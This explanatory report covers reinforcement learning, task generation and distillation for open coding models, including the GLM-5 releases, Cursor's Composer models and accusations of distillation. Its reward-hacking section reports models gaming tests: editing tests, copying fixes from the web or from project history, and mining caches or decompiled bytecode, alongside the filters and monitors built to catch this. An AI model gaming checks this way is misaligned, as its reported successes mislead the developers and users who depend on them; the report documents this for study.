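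A model that never succeeds can't start learning through reinforcement learning. In *CodeScout*, Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to find the parts of a project that an issue concerns. Their smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored close to zero, so they fine-tuned it on 4,000 perfect sessions from their 14-billion-parameter model before using reinforcement learning.

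Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences when the reward includes more than the test result. Suppose all eight attempts pass, but one loses 0.01 for being slow. The standard deviation is then tiny, so the slow attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had been the only one to fail. Without the division, it gets −0.00875. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor's research team, 2026) gives this exaggeration as the reason for leaving out the division. Sutawika and colleagues also subtract only the mean. The GLM-5 Team use the full formula for reasoning problems but subtract only the mean for agent tasks.

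### Building tasks in bulk

SWE-bench supplies tasks for testing models, but there are too few to train on, and training on them would invalidate the test. Each new task needs an installed project, a description of the problem and tests that check whether a solution works. Installing an old version of a project with all its dependencies used to take a person hours.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) assembled 2,438 Python tasks from real projects, each with a working installation and unit tests, in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. *R2E-Gym* (2025) points out that SWE-Gym's reliance on issues and tests written by people limits the supply of tasks. R2E-Gym instead starts from ordinary changes in a project's history and has a language model write the missing tests and issue text.

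SWE-smith, also from 2025, goes further by creating the bugs. It takes a working project, breaks the code in various ways, and keeps each change that makes an existing test fail. One installation of a project can then serve hundreds of tasks. Sutawika and colleagues took 39,000 usable tasks from SWE-smith, all from just 128 repositories. Invented bugs may differ from the ones people make, though, and 128 projects is a narrow sample of software.

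The same tasks can train a model to find the code that needs changing if the reward is different. For CodeScout, Sutawika and colleagues based the reward on how well the files and functions the model named matched those changed in the real fix. This didn't require running tests, so they didn't need to install the projects' dependencies. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 40.3 for finding the right functions on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 34.1 for an earlier 32-billion-parameter search model.

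By early 2026, Z.ai had automated most of the work of building training environments. Its software analyses a repository, installs it, works out how to run the tests, and identifies the tests that failed before the real fix and passed after it. The GLM-5 Team report more than 10,000 such environments, from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages. They also built thousands of command-line tasks, some from web pages about programming. For the tasks from web pages, an agent writes each task and its tests, runs a validation script on them, and revises the task until it passes.

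### What open models gained in 2024 and 2025

The first results came from fairly small experiments. Pan and colleagues reported gains of up to 19 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and the smaller SWE-bench Lite. They got their best score on Verified, 32.0%, by having a second model, a "verifier", choose among several attempts.

DeepSWE-Preview, which the Agentica project and Together AI released in July 2025, is the clearest early case of pure reinforcement learning. They started from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and trained it on about 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks, without using sessions from a stronger model. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 23% to 42.2%, and reached 59% when a verifier chose among 16 attempts.

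Two other models from 2025 reached nearly the same score with different training methods. SWE-agent-LM-32B, built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored 40.2% after supervised fine-tuning on about 5,000 successful sessions in SWE-smith tasks. This was distillation, because a stronger closed model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had produced most of those sessions. Meta's SWE-RL used reinforcement learning on Llama 3.3 70B, and the resulting model scored 41.0%. SWE-RL ran no tests during training and instead rewarded a proposed change for resembling the human-written one. That reward takes little compute to calculate, but it penalises a correct solution that looks different.

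The three scores come from different harnesses, so they are weak evidence of which route is best. They do show that an open model of 32 to 70 billion parameters could reach about 40% with a modest amount of extra training. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 74.9% on the same benchmark.

### Training on long attempts

Some attempts at a coding task finish in minutes, and others take hours. If a large training run waits for the slowest attempt before each update, most of its processors sit idle. Z.ai therefore trained GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, asynchronously. One set of processors generated attempts continuously, over a thousand at a time, while another updated the weights whenever enough attempts had finished.

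This creates a new problem, because the model may change several times while an attempt is still running. Training then adjusts the current model using text that older versions wrote. To correct for this, the GLM-5 Team compute a ratio for each token:

ρ = (probability of the token under the current model) / (probability when the token was generated).

They multiply the token's adjustment by ρ and drop the token if ρ falls outside a set range. They also discard attempts that began under a version that is now too old, and attempts that failed only because the container crashed.

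Using groups adds to the waiting because the program can't compute a group's average until the last attempt finishes. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one attempt per task. A second network, the value model, predicts the final reward from the attempt so far, and the advantage depends on how the outcome compares with that prediction. The value model roughly doubles the memory needed for training. The coding experiment allowed ρ to range from 0.2 to 4, so a token was dropped if the current model was less than a fifth as likely, or more than four times as likely, to write it as the version that generated it.

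Hou and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model. It scored 23.0% on SWE-bench Verified before training, 27.0% after training with groups, and 29.8% after training with single attempts. Training with single attempts therefore gained 34 tasks out of 500, but only 14 more than training with groups. That 14-task difference could be chance, and they report repeated test runs only for their maths results.

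Z.ai used the single-attempt method for GLM-5.2, its June 2026 model. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Z.ai also made the change because it had to cut GLM-5.2's long attempts into pieces, which made it hard to average across a group.

Other Chinese developers also use reinforcement learning. Alibaba's report on Qwen3-Coder-Next describes creating large numbers of coding tasks, with tests and containers, for both mid-training and reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to teach Kimi K2.5 to divide a job among agents working in parallel.

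### The same base model twice: GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

It is usually hard to tell how much of a new model's improvement comes from reinforcement learning. GLM-5 scored about 20% higher than GLM-4.7 on average across eight benchmarks, but Z.ai had also built a much larger model and trained it on more text. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, is a far cleaner case. According to Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, the company kept GLM-5.2's base model and changed only the post-training. These are the card's coding results:

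| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0 | 88.2 | +7.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 4.6 | 28.3 | +23.7 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 46.2 | 66.9 | +20.7 |
| NL2Repo | 48.9 | 58.0 | +9.1 |
| ProgramBench ("almost solved") | 9.5 | 19.0 | +9.5 |
| SWE-Marathon 1.1 | 19.4 | 42.5 | +23.1 |

(DeepSWE here is a benchmark, not the 2025 model with a similar name.)

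The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 looks small because the test leaves little room for improvement. All eight models on the card, open and closed, score between 81.0% and 88.8%. The difference is much clearer on the newer version 3.0, where the score rose sixfold. Luck is an unlikely explanation for that rise, because Z.ai ran each task three times and allowed up to ten hours per attempt.

The two releases were less than eight weeks apart and used the same base model, so neither its size nor its pretraining data can explain the gains. A developer with a good open base model can evidently still improve it a great deal. Scores on exploit-writing tests also more than doubled.

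The comparison doesn't show which part of post-training produced the improvement. In its launch post, Z.ai credited "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute spent training on them". It also wanted its tasks to look less like coding exercises and more like real expert work, according to a passage quoted by Constellation Research. But Z.ai hasn't published the number of environments or the amount of compute, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

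Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a commentary in an AI newsletter, argues that the gains come mainly from reinforcement learning rather than from distilling American models, because a developer can't copy environments, or the machinery for running them, from another model's answers. The argument is persuasive, but stronger models' outputs could still have played a smaller role elsewhere in post-training, and Z.ai's description of the recipe is too brief to show whether they did.

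Z.ai might also have built training tasks that resemble the benchmarks. The same commentary says that many AI companies buy training data for benchmarks on which they are behind, but it describes GLM-5.3's scores as genuine. Proximal, an outside company, ran FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software projects, and ranked GLM-5.3 second and GLM-5.2 fifth, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. This ranking supports the claim that GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2, but it doesn't confirm the exact size of the gains in the table.

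### Cursor's Composer models

A company doesn't need a base model of its own to do this kind of training. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, released Composer 2 in March 2026. Users soon spotted references to Kimi in it, and Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial partnership.

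A Cursor executive told users that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute to specialise the model as Moonshot had used to train it. For Code Llama in 2023, roughly three-quarters of the compute went into the base model.

Cursor first continued pretraining Kimi K2.5, mostly on code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate its customers' requests. To test whether the first stage helped the second, it trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model with different amounts of continued pretraining, then gave each the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards.

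The agent in training worked in the same harness as the finished product, with the same tools. Cursor's research team tested the base model in that harness too, which makes its results unusually informative:

| Model and source of score | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's own figures | – | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Kimi K2.5, in Cursor's harness | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
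| Composer 2, in Cursor's harness | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has repair tasks in several programming languages, Composer 2 gained 8.6 points over Kimi K2.5 as measured in Cursor's harness, but only 0.7 over the score Moonshot reported for Kimi. Much of the training may therefore have taught the model to use Cursor's tools. There was some real improvement as well, since the gain on Terminal-Bench is at least 10.9 points by either comparison. The largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions. Its requests are shorter and vaguer than those in public benchmarks, and its solutions are much longer, with a median of 181 changed lines compared with 7 to 10. These tasks are closer to real work, but they are also the kind Cursor trained the model to do, and outsiders can't run the test.

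As Cursor trained Composer 2 with reinforcement learning, both pass@1 and pass@k for a large k rose on tasks kept out of training. This suggests that the model learned to solve some problems it had previously been very unlikely to solve, at least after heavy training on a narrow range of work. Some researchers argue instead that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent at things it could already do occasionally. In that case, pass@1 would rise but pass@k for a large k would stay about the same.

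The reward covered more than passing tests. Cursor subtracted a penalty for effort,

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the first 3 units of effort cost as much as the 9 units between 15 and 24. The model therefore learns to be quick with easy requests and can still work for a long time on hard ones. Other rewards dealt with habits that appeared during training, such as writing long chains of reasoning into code comments.

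Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi base and found a way to correct single mistakes inside a long attempt. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model calling a tool that doesn't exist. The training program inserts a hint at that point, listing the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model, for that turn only, to produce similar probabilities without the hint.

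Cursor offers both Composer models only through its own product, so an open-weight model became the base of a closed one. Cursor has since begun training models jointly with SpaceXAI, starting with Grok 4.5. Cursor's *Grok 4.5* describes the model as less narrowly focused on coding than Composer 2.5.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means passing the tests without doing the task. In the example with eight attempts, suppose one of the two successful attempts repaired the calendar library and the other copied the official fix from the web. Both get an advantage of +1.73, so training makes both behaviours more likely.

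The crudest ways to cheat are to write code that returns the expected answers for the known test cases, or to edit the tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that makes both easy, compares ways of catching them. A language model judge was very good at recognising clear cases, and extra hidden tests added little. Hidden tests may be more useful for longer tasks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents visible tests that check each feature separately, then runs hidden tests that use the features together. An agent that has written code only to pass the visible tests is likely to fail the hidden ones.

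Agents that can use a command line can cheat in subtler ways. During training, a model from Poolside, a company that trains coding models, jumped to the top of the SWE-bench Pro leaderboard without a similar gain on other benchmarks. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* explains that the model had learned to look up the fixes in the projects' stored history, the same shortcut that CAIS blocked in its own tests. After Poolside removed the history, it found other kinds of hack, some of which no repair to the benchmark could prevent.

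It is especially easy to leave shortcuts in tasks that software generates in bulk. Cursor's Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. For some of them, an agent deleted a feature from a working project, and the model had to write it again. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file from a Python type checker, worked out its format and recovered the signature of the deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a software interface. Cursor found these cases by having other agents monitor the training.

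Z.ai's GLM-5.2 fetched reference solutions from sites such as GitHub more often in training than the weaker GLM-5.1 had, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Z.ai added a filter that uses fixed rules to flag suspicious commands. A separate language model then checks each flagged command, and the system blocks it if the model classifies it as a shortcut. The rules reduce the number of commands the slower model has to check, and the model's check keeps the system from blocking legitimate commands.

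The filter doesn't seem to have eliminated the hacking. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post on a stricter version of SWE-Bench Pro, reports that GLM-5.2 scored about 21 points lower with controls against hacking than without them. The controls could also have blocked some legitimate work, but a drop that large suggests that GLM-5.2 was often finding answers instead of working them out.

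Closed models do the same. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit at Cursor, which found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix rather than derived it in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro. Cursor competes with Anthropic, so it has an interest in the result, but scores also fell sharply when Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that such scores mislead because a programmer fixing a new bug can't look up how someone later fixed it.

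Benchmark organisers have tightened their rules in response. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* requires a full record of every successful attempt and scores any that relied on a hack as zero.

According to Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, rules and a language-model judge screened the NL2Repo attempts for forbidden downloads, and a model inspected some of the SWE-Marathon solutions. The card lists no comparable check for DeepSWE, so part of the 20.7-point gain on that benchmark could come from the model getting better at finding existing solutions. The published scores can't show how much.

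## Controlled experiments: what specialised training transfers and what distillation adds

A benchmark score can also rise because training taught a model one kind of task and little else. Researchers can check this by testing a model on tasks left out of its extra training, both before and after that training. Before-and-after tests can also show how much a model gains by copying a stronger one, but the companies that argue about copying have not published such comparisons for their flagship models.

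### Models trained to repair issues

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven public models that other groups had trained for SWE-bench, comparing each with the model it started from.

Their new tasks all came from Django, the web framework that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified, so any improvement in general skill from the training should have been easy to find there. The test set has 359 methods (functions that belong to a class), with a median length of four lines. In the generation task, the model gets a description of a method and the rest of its file, and writes the method. In completion, it gets the file up to about halfway through a method and writes the rest of the method. In repair, it gets a file with one broken method and the error output from the tests, and returns a corrected method.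 The model has one prompt, one attempt and no harness, and succeeds if its code passes Django's own tests. Shibaev and colleagues also used 341 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained algorithm problems.

The table gives each model's change from its starting model, in percentage points:

| Model | Starting model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
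|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
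| SWE-agent-LM-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | Qwen3-32B | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model gained at least 13 points on SWE-bench Verified, but 18 of the 28 other results fell. Many of the changes are small enough to be chance, since a score near 60% on 359 tasks has a standard error of about 2.6 points. But the directions follow a pattern, with six of the seven models getting slightly better at generation and six getting worse at repair, the task that looks closest to the one they had trained on.

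The largest losses came partly from formatting. SWE-agent-LM-7B fell from 52.9% to 5.9% on generation, mostly because it wrapped its code in extra tags, so the test program couldn't read it. Shibaev and colleagues traced 47% of the new failures on the Django tasks to format or indentation, and the rest to actual mistakes in the code. The average score on the Django tasks fell by about 8.5 points across all seven models, but by only 1.6 points without SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B. The study is therefore much better evidence that this training doesn't help with other tasks than that it makes models worse at them.

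Testing without a harness also put these models at a disadvantage, because they had learned to work in one. Shibaev and colleagues ran the generation task again inside the SWE-agent harness, with a limit of ten steps. SWE-agent-LM-32B passed 39.6% of the tasks, and the model it started from passed 8.6%, so the training carried over to a new task when the model could work in its usual harness. With 75 steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B reached 63.5%, still slightly below the 66.6% it scored from a single prompt. They didn't give the starting model 75 steps, so it may have trailed partly because it needs more steps to finish. Even so, the result agrees with Cursor's experience with Composer 2, where much of the apparent gain was skill with one set of tools.

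DeepSWE-Preview, which was trained with reinforcement learning alone, was the only model with more gains than losses. This training may have disturbed its other skills less, but it is only one model, and it started from a different model than the other six. Its best result, the gain in repair, may also be overstated. In 89 of the 359 repair tasks, the broken code was a failed attempt by DeepSWE's own starting model, Qwen3-32B, which may have lowered the baseline against which the gain was measured.

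### Training on one Django task at a time

Public models differ in many ways, so Shibaev and colleagues also trained their own. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on one task at a time, using 3,180 other Django methods. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. To prevent leaks between the training and test data, they kept classes that inherit code from each other in the same set.

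| Starting model | Trained on | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | nothing further | 64.1 | 60.2 | 47.4 | 28.2 |
| | generation | 71.0 | 54.6 | 42.9 | 22.9 |
| | completion | 66.0 | 74.7 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| | repair | 69.1 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | nothing further | 52.9 | 51.0 | 17.8 | 15.2 |
| | generation | 58.2 | 50.1 | 15.9 | 16.4 |
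| | completion | 19.8 | 64.1 | 1.4 | 15.0 |
| | repair | 55.7 | 51.3 | 41.0 | 15.0 |

All six models improved on the task they trained on, by 5 to 23 points. On other tasks, 13 of the 18 scores fell. Training on repair raised generation scores at both model sizes, by 5.0 and 2.8 points, so some training may transfer between tasks that both end in writing a whole method. Training on completion lowered scores on other tasks the most. Shibaev and colleagues attribute the collapse in the 7-billion-parameter completion model's scores to overfitting to the output format, because the model kept writing only the second half of a method when the task called for all of it.

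The experiments did not include a model trained on all three tasks together, which would be closer to what large developers do. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on a wide range of tasks, and it improved on all six coding benchmarks that Z.ai reported. That might reflect general skill or many narrow skills learned side by side. For a small model tuned for SWE-bench, the Django results are a good reason to read its score as a measure of issue repair in one harness.

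### A general model ahead of a larger code model

*FindStatBench* (Dan, 2026) compared a general model with a specialised one on mathematical programming. The 2,329 tasks come from FindStat, a public database about combinatorial objects such as permutations and graphs. For each task, the model reads a mathematical description with at most five worked examples and writes a Python function. The function either computes a number from an object, such as how many entries in a permutation are larger than the next one, or turns one object into another. The score is the share of hidden test objects that the functions handle correctly.

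Alibaba's general Qwen3-235B scored 46.4%, and its code model Qwen3-Coder-480B scored 39.9%, despite having twice as many parameters. The general model's 6.5-point lead was wider on tasks that transform objects (7.8 points) than on tasks that compute numbers (4.1), and Dan suggests that specialising in code helps mainly with computing numbers. If only perfect functions count, the overall lead shrinks to 3.0 points.

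The comparison can't show that specialisation caused any of this, because the two models also differ in size, training data and post-training, and nobody has published a version of the 480-billion-parameter model without the code specialisation. FindStatBench also rewards mathematical skill and allows no tools, while Alibaba built Qwen3-Coder for agent work. Hui and colleagues' experiment with training mixes is cleaner because it changed only the data, and in it training on code alone cut maths scores by more than half. The same may have happened here on a larger scale. A general open model can also match some closed ones on these tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 55.1% against 56.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Dan tested cheaper closed models and left out the most capable ones.

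### How distillation works

In its original form, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's full set of probabilities. If the teacher gives token v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), training reduces

loss = −Σ p(v) log q(v),

summed over all tokens v that could come next. Suppose a function's last line starts with `return`, and the teacher gives `total` a probability of 0.6 and `result` 0.3. The student learns from that one position that both are reasonable and that the first is likelier.

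Closed models generally don't reveal these probabilities. A developer who copies one gets only the text, so the loss at each position becomes −log q(y), where y is the token the teacher sampled. Averaged over many samples, this loss equals the full formula, but each sample carries much less information. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore describes today's practice as closer to training on synthetic data than to distillation in the technical sense.

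Distillation on answers trains the student on requests paired with the teacher's replies, including the teacher's reasoning if the developer can get it. Distillation on agent sessions trains the student to reproduce each command the teacher wrote in a successful session, given everything before it. These sessions include examples of the teacher searching a project and recovering from errors. But they cover only situations the teacher got into, and a weaker model will soon make mistakes that the teacher never made.

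"On-policy" distillation deals with this by training the student on its own attempts. The teacher computes the probability it would have given each token in an attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This needs access to the teacher's probabilities, so it works best with an open teacher or the developer's own. In 2025, Microsoft researchers removed that need by training another network to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and rewarding the student for answers that network couldn't tell apart from the teacher's.

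### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

Early experiments suggested that imitation was a weak way to improve a model. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's style, and human raters judged their answers competitive with ChatGPT's. But the models closed little or none of the gap on tests of knowledge and coding, and more imitation data barely helped. Scores rose with a larger base model, and also when a model imitated ChatGPT on one narrow task and was tested on that task.

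Two things have changed since. The base models are far better, and the teachers now write out long reasoning, which gives the student more to learn than a short answer does. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 includes a direct comparison from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. One copy went through large-scale reinforcement learning, and another trained on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) has a similar test. It starts from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on a teacher's answers, then adds either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation. AIME is a mathematics competition:

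| Starting model | Further training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1's answers | 72.6 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, distilled on answers | none | 55.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, distilled on answers | reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, distilled on answers | on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 60.3 |

(The two reports use different sets of LiveCodeBench problems.)

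Learning from a teacher model outperformed reinforcement learning by a wide margin in both tests. In Alibaba's test it also took less processor time, 1,800 hours compared with 17,920, though those figures exclude training the teacher. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

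Both tests cover mathematics and short programs, and there is less evidence on agent sessions. The smallest CodeScout model was trained to imitate sessions from the 14-billion-parameter one before its own reinforcement learning. After both stages, it scored 28.2 for finding the right functions on SWE-bench Verified, well below the 40.3 of its teacher, which had trained by reinforcement learning alone. Sutawika and colleagues didn't use a closed model as the teacher, so this is also a small example of distillation from one open model to another.

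### The accusations and the replies

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and of using new methods to get past OpenAI's defences, according to Bloomberg's account in the Taipei Times (2026). Anthropic followed eleven days later with numbers. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

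| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, tool use |

Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, request metadata and signs in the infrastructure, and that industry partners confirmed some of its findings. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published its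 R1 paper. The company said web pages in its training data contained answers from OpenAI's models, but that it hadn't deliberately added synthetic OpenAI data in the last phase of pretraining.

The US government joined in during July 2026, when the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). But Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3. That is still very little time to train a whole model, but a developer could add a batch of fine-tuning data in that time. China rejected the claims and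 said its AI industry had made its progress independently (The News International 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Outside researchers complained about a lack of evidence (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the strongest official claim in a joint advisory in September, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of six companies' strategy. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai in addition to Anthropic's three. In the same month, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of distillation, including Xiaomi, and described Alibaba's campaign as the largest, according to a news story carried by the radio station WDEZ.

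Anthropic's account is detailed enough to make it likely that large-scale copying took place. But Anthropic has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and argues in the same post for limits on chip exports to China. The bigger weakness is that access records show what a developer asked for but don't measure how much its model improved.

### How much the copying helped

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether distillation could make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power. It estimates, with little confidence, that training on a stronger model's outputs cuts the compute needed for a broad range of skills severalfold, but less than tenfold. The savings can be much larger on a single benchmark, and they shrink as the student model gets smaller. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5 models, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%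 on AIME and the 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 28.9%.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo 3 models and writes Interconnects, thinks distillation matters less than that for today's best open models. Lambert accepts that the amounts were large. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion in Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set. Lambert dismisses DeepSeek's share as negligible, perhaps too quickly. At the same length per exchange, it comes to 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion. However, Anthropic's description suggests that DeepSeek used part of its share for other things.

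Lambert mainly argues that reinforcement learning, which comes after fine-tuning, needs the student's own attempts, so a developer can't buy them from Anthropic. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* describes copied sessions as a starting point, followed by a long process of filtering and reinforcement learning. They help most when a model enters a new field. The strongest teacher is often not the best one, because its outputs can fit badly with the rest of the student's training. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to have influenced Kimi K3.

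If copying isn't the main reason companies with so much less compute keep up, something else must be. Lambert's commentary on GLM-5.3 points to Z.ai's skill, its ties to Tsinghua University, its narrower focus, and faster releases. It also reports that American data companies sell training environments to Chinese developers. According to Interconnects, the leading American companies pay very high prices for new environments, and their followers buy them later at a steep discount. Lambert admits that the size of this market is uncertain.

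The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Epoch AI also thinks that developers need their own reinforcement learning, and a several-fold saving in compute is compatible with distillation being only one of several causes. Copying and reinforcement learning also overlap. Anthropic says that developers use Claude to write training tasks and grade answers as well, so a closed model can contribute to reinforcement learning without the student imitating its output. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy goes well beyond what the published experiments support.

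### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most informative experiment would compare models trained from the same base. A developer could repeat its post-training without the closed models' outputs and publish both sets of scores. Outsiders could run a smaller version by training three copies of an open base model with the same tasks, harness and compute. One copy would imitate a closed model's sessions, one would imitate an open model's, and one would learn only from its own attempts. Testing all three on unfamiliar kinds of task would also show whether imitation produces the narrow gains that Shibaev and colleagues found.

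Cutting off access would be another test. If distillation is the core of Chinese developers' strategy, their progress should slow sharply and stay slow. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that losing access wouldn't slow them much, while Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies most. The result could be hard to interpret, though, because a developer that loses Claude can use an open model as a teacher instead. The American company Thinking Machines chose to do this, using outputs from Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its model Inkling, according to the investment firm Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*.

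A model's uneven strengths may also hint at how it was trained. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but poorly at writing exploits. Claude's safeguards block advanced exploit requests, so a model that learned mostly from Claude would have seen few examples. The same gap would appear if the developer hadn't yet built training environments for exploits. GLM-5.3's exploit scores, by contrast, more than doubled after extra post-training on an unchanged base. Distillation from Claude can hardly explain that gain, though Z.ai could have used another teacher model.

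## Benchmark scores published by developers, 2023 to 2026

Nearly every open-weight release comes with a table comparing the new model with closed ones. Since August 2023, these tables have repeatedly shown an open model matching or narrowly beating a leading closed model on at least one coding test. Closed models have usually kept a clear lead on harder tests, often in the same table.

### The claims to have beaten GPT-4

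Meta released Code Llama on 24 August 2023. Within two days, two groups had fine-tuned its 34-billion-parameter versions and said their models beat GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on HumanEval. The start-up Phind reported pass@1 scores of 67.6% and 69.5% for its two models, against 67% for GPT-4. The Code Llama models it started from scored 48.8% and 53.7%, according to The Decoder's *Fine-tuned Meta Code Llama outperforms GPT-4 in key benchmark*. Microsoft's WizardLM team then reported 73.2% for WizardCoder-Python-34B.

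Phind's first model beat GPT-4 by only one of HumanEval's 164 problems. The bigger weakness was that Phind and WizardLM both took GPT-4's score from OpenAI's March 2023 report. When WizardLM tested OpenAI's models through the API in late August, GPT-4 scored 82%, and the older GPT-3.5 scored 72.5%, up from 48.1% in the report. WizardCoder was 6 points ahead of GPT-4 on the March figure but 9 points behind on the August one. WizardLM disclosed both figures but based its headline claim on the March one.

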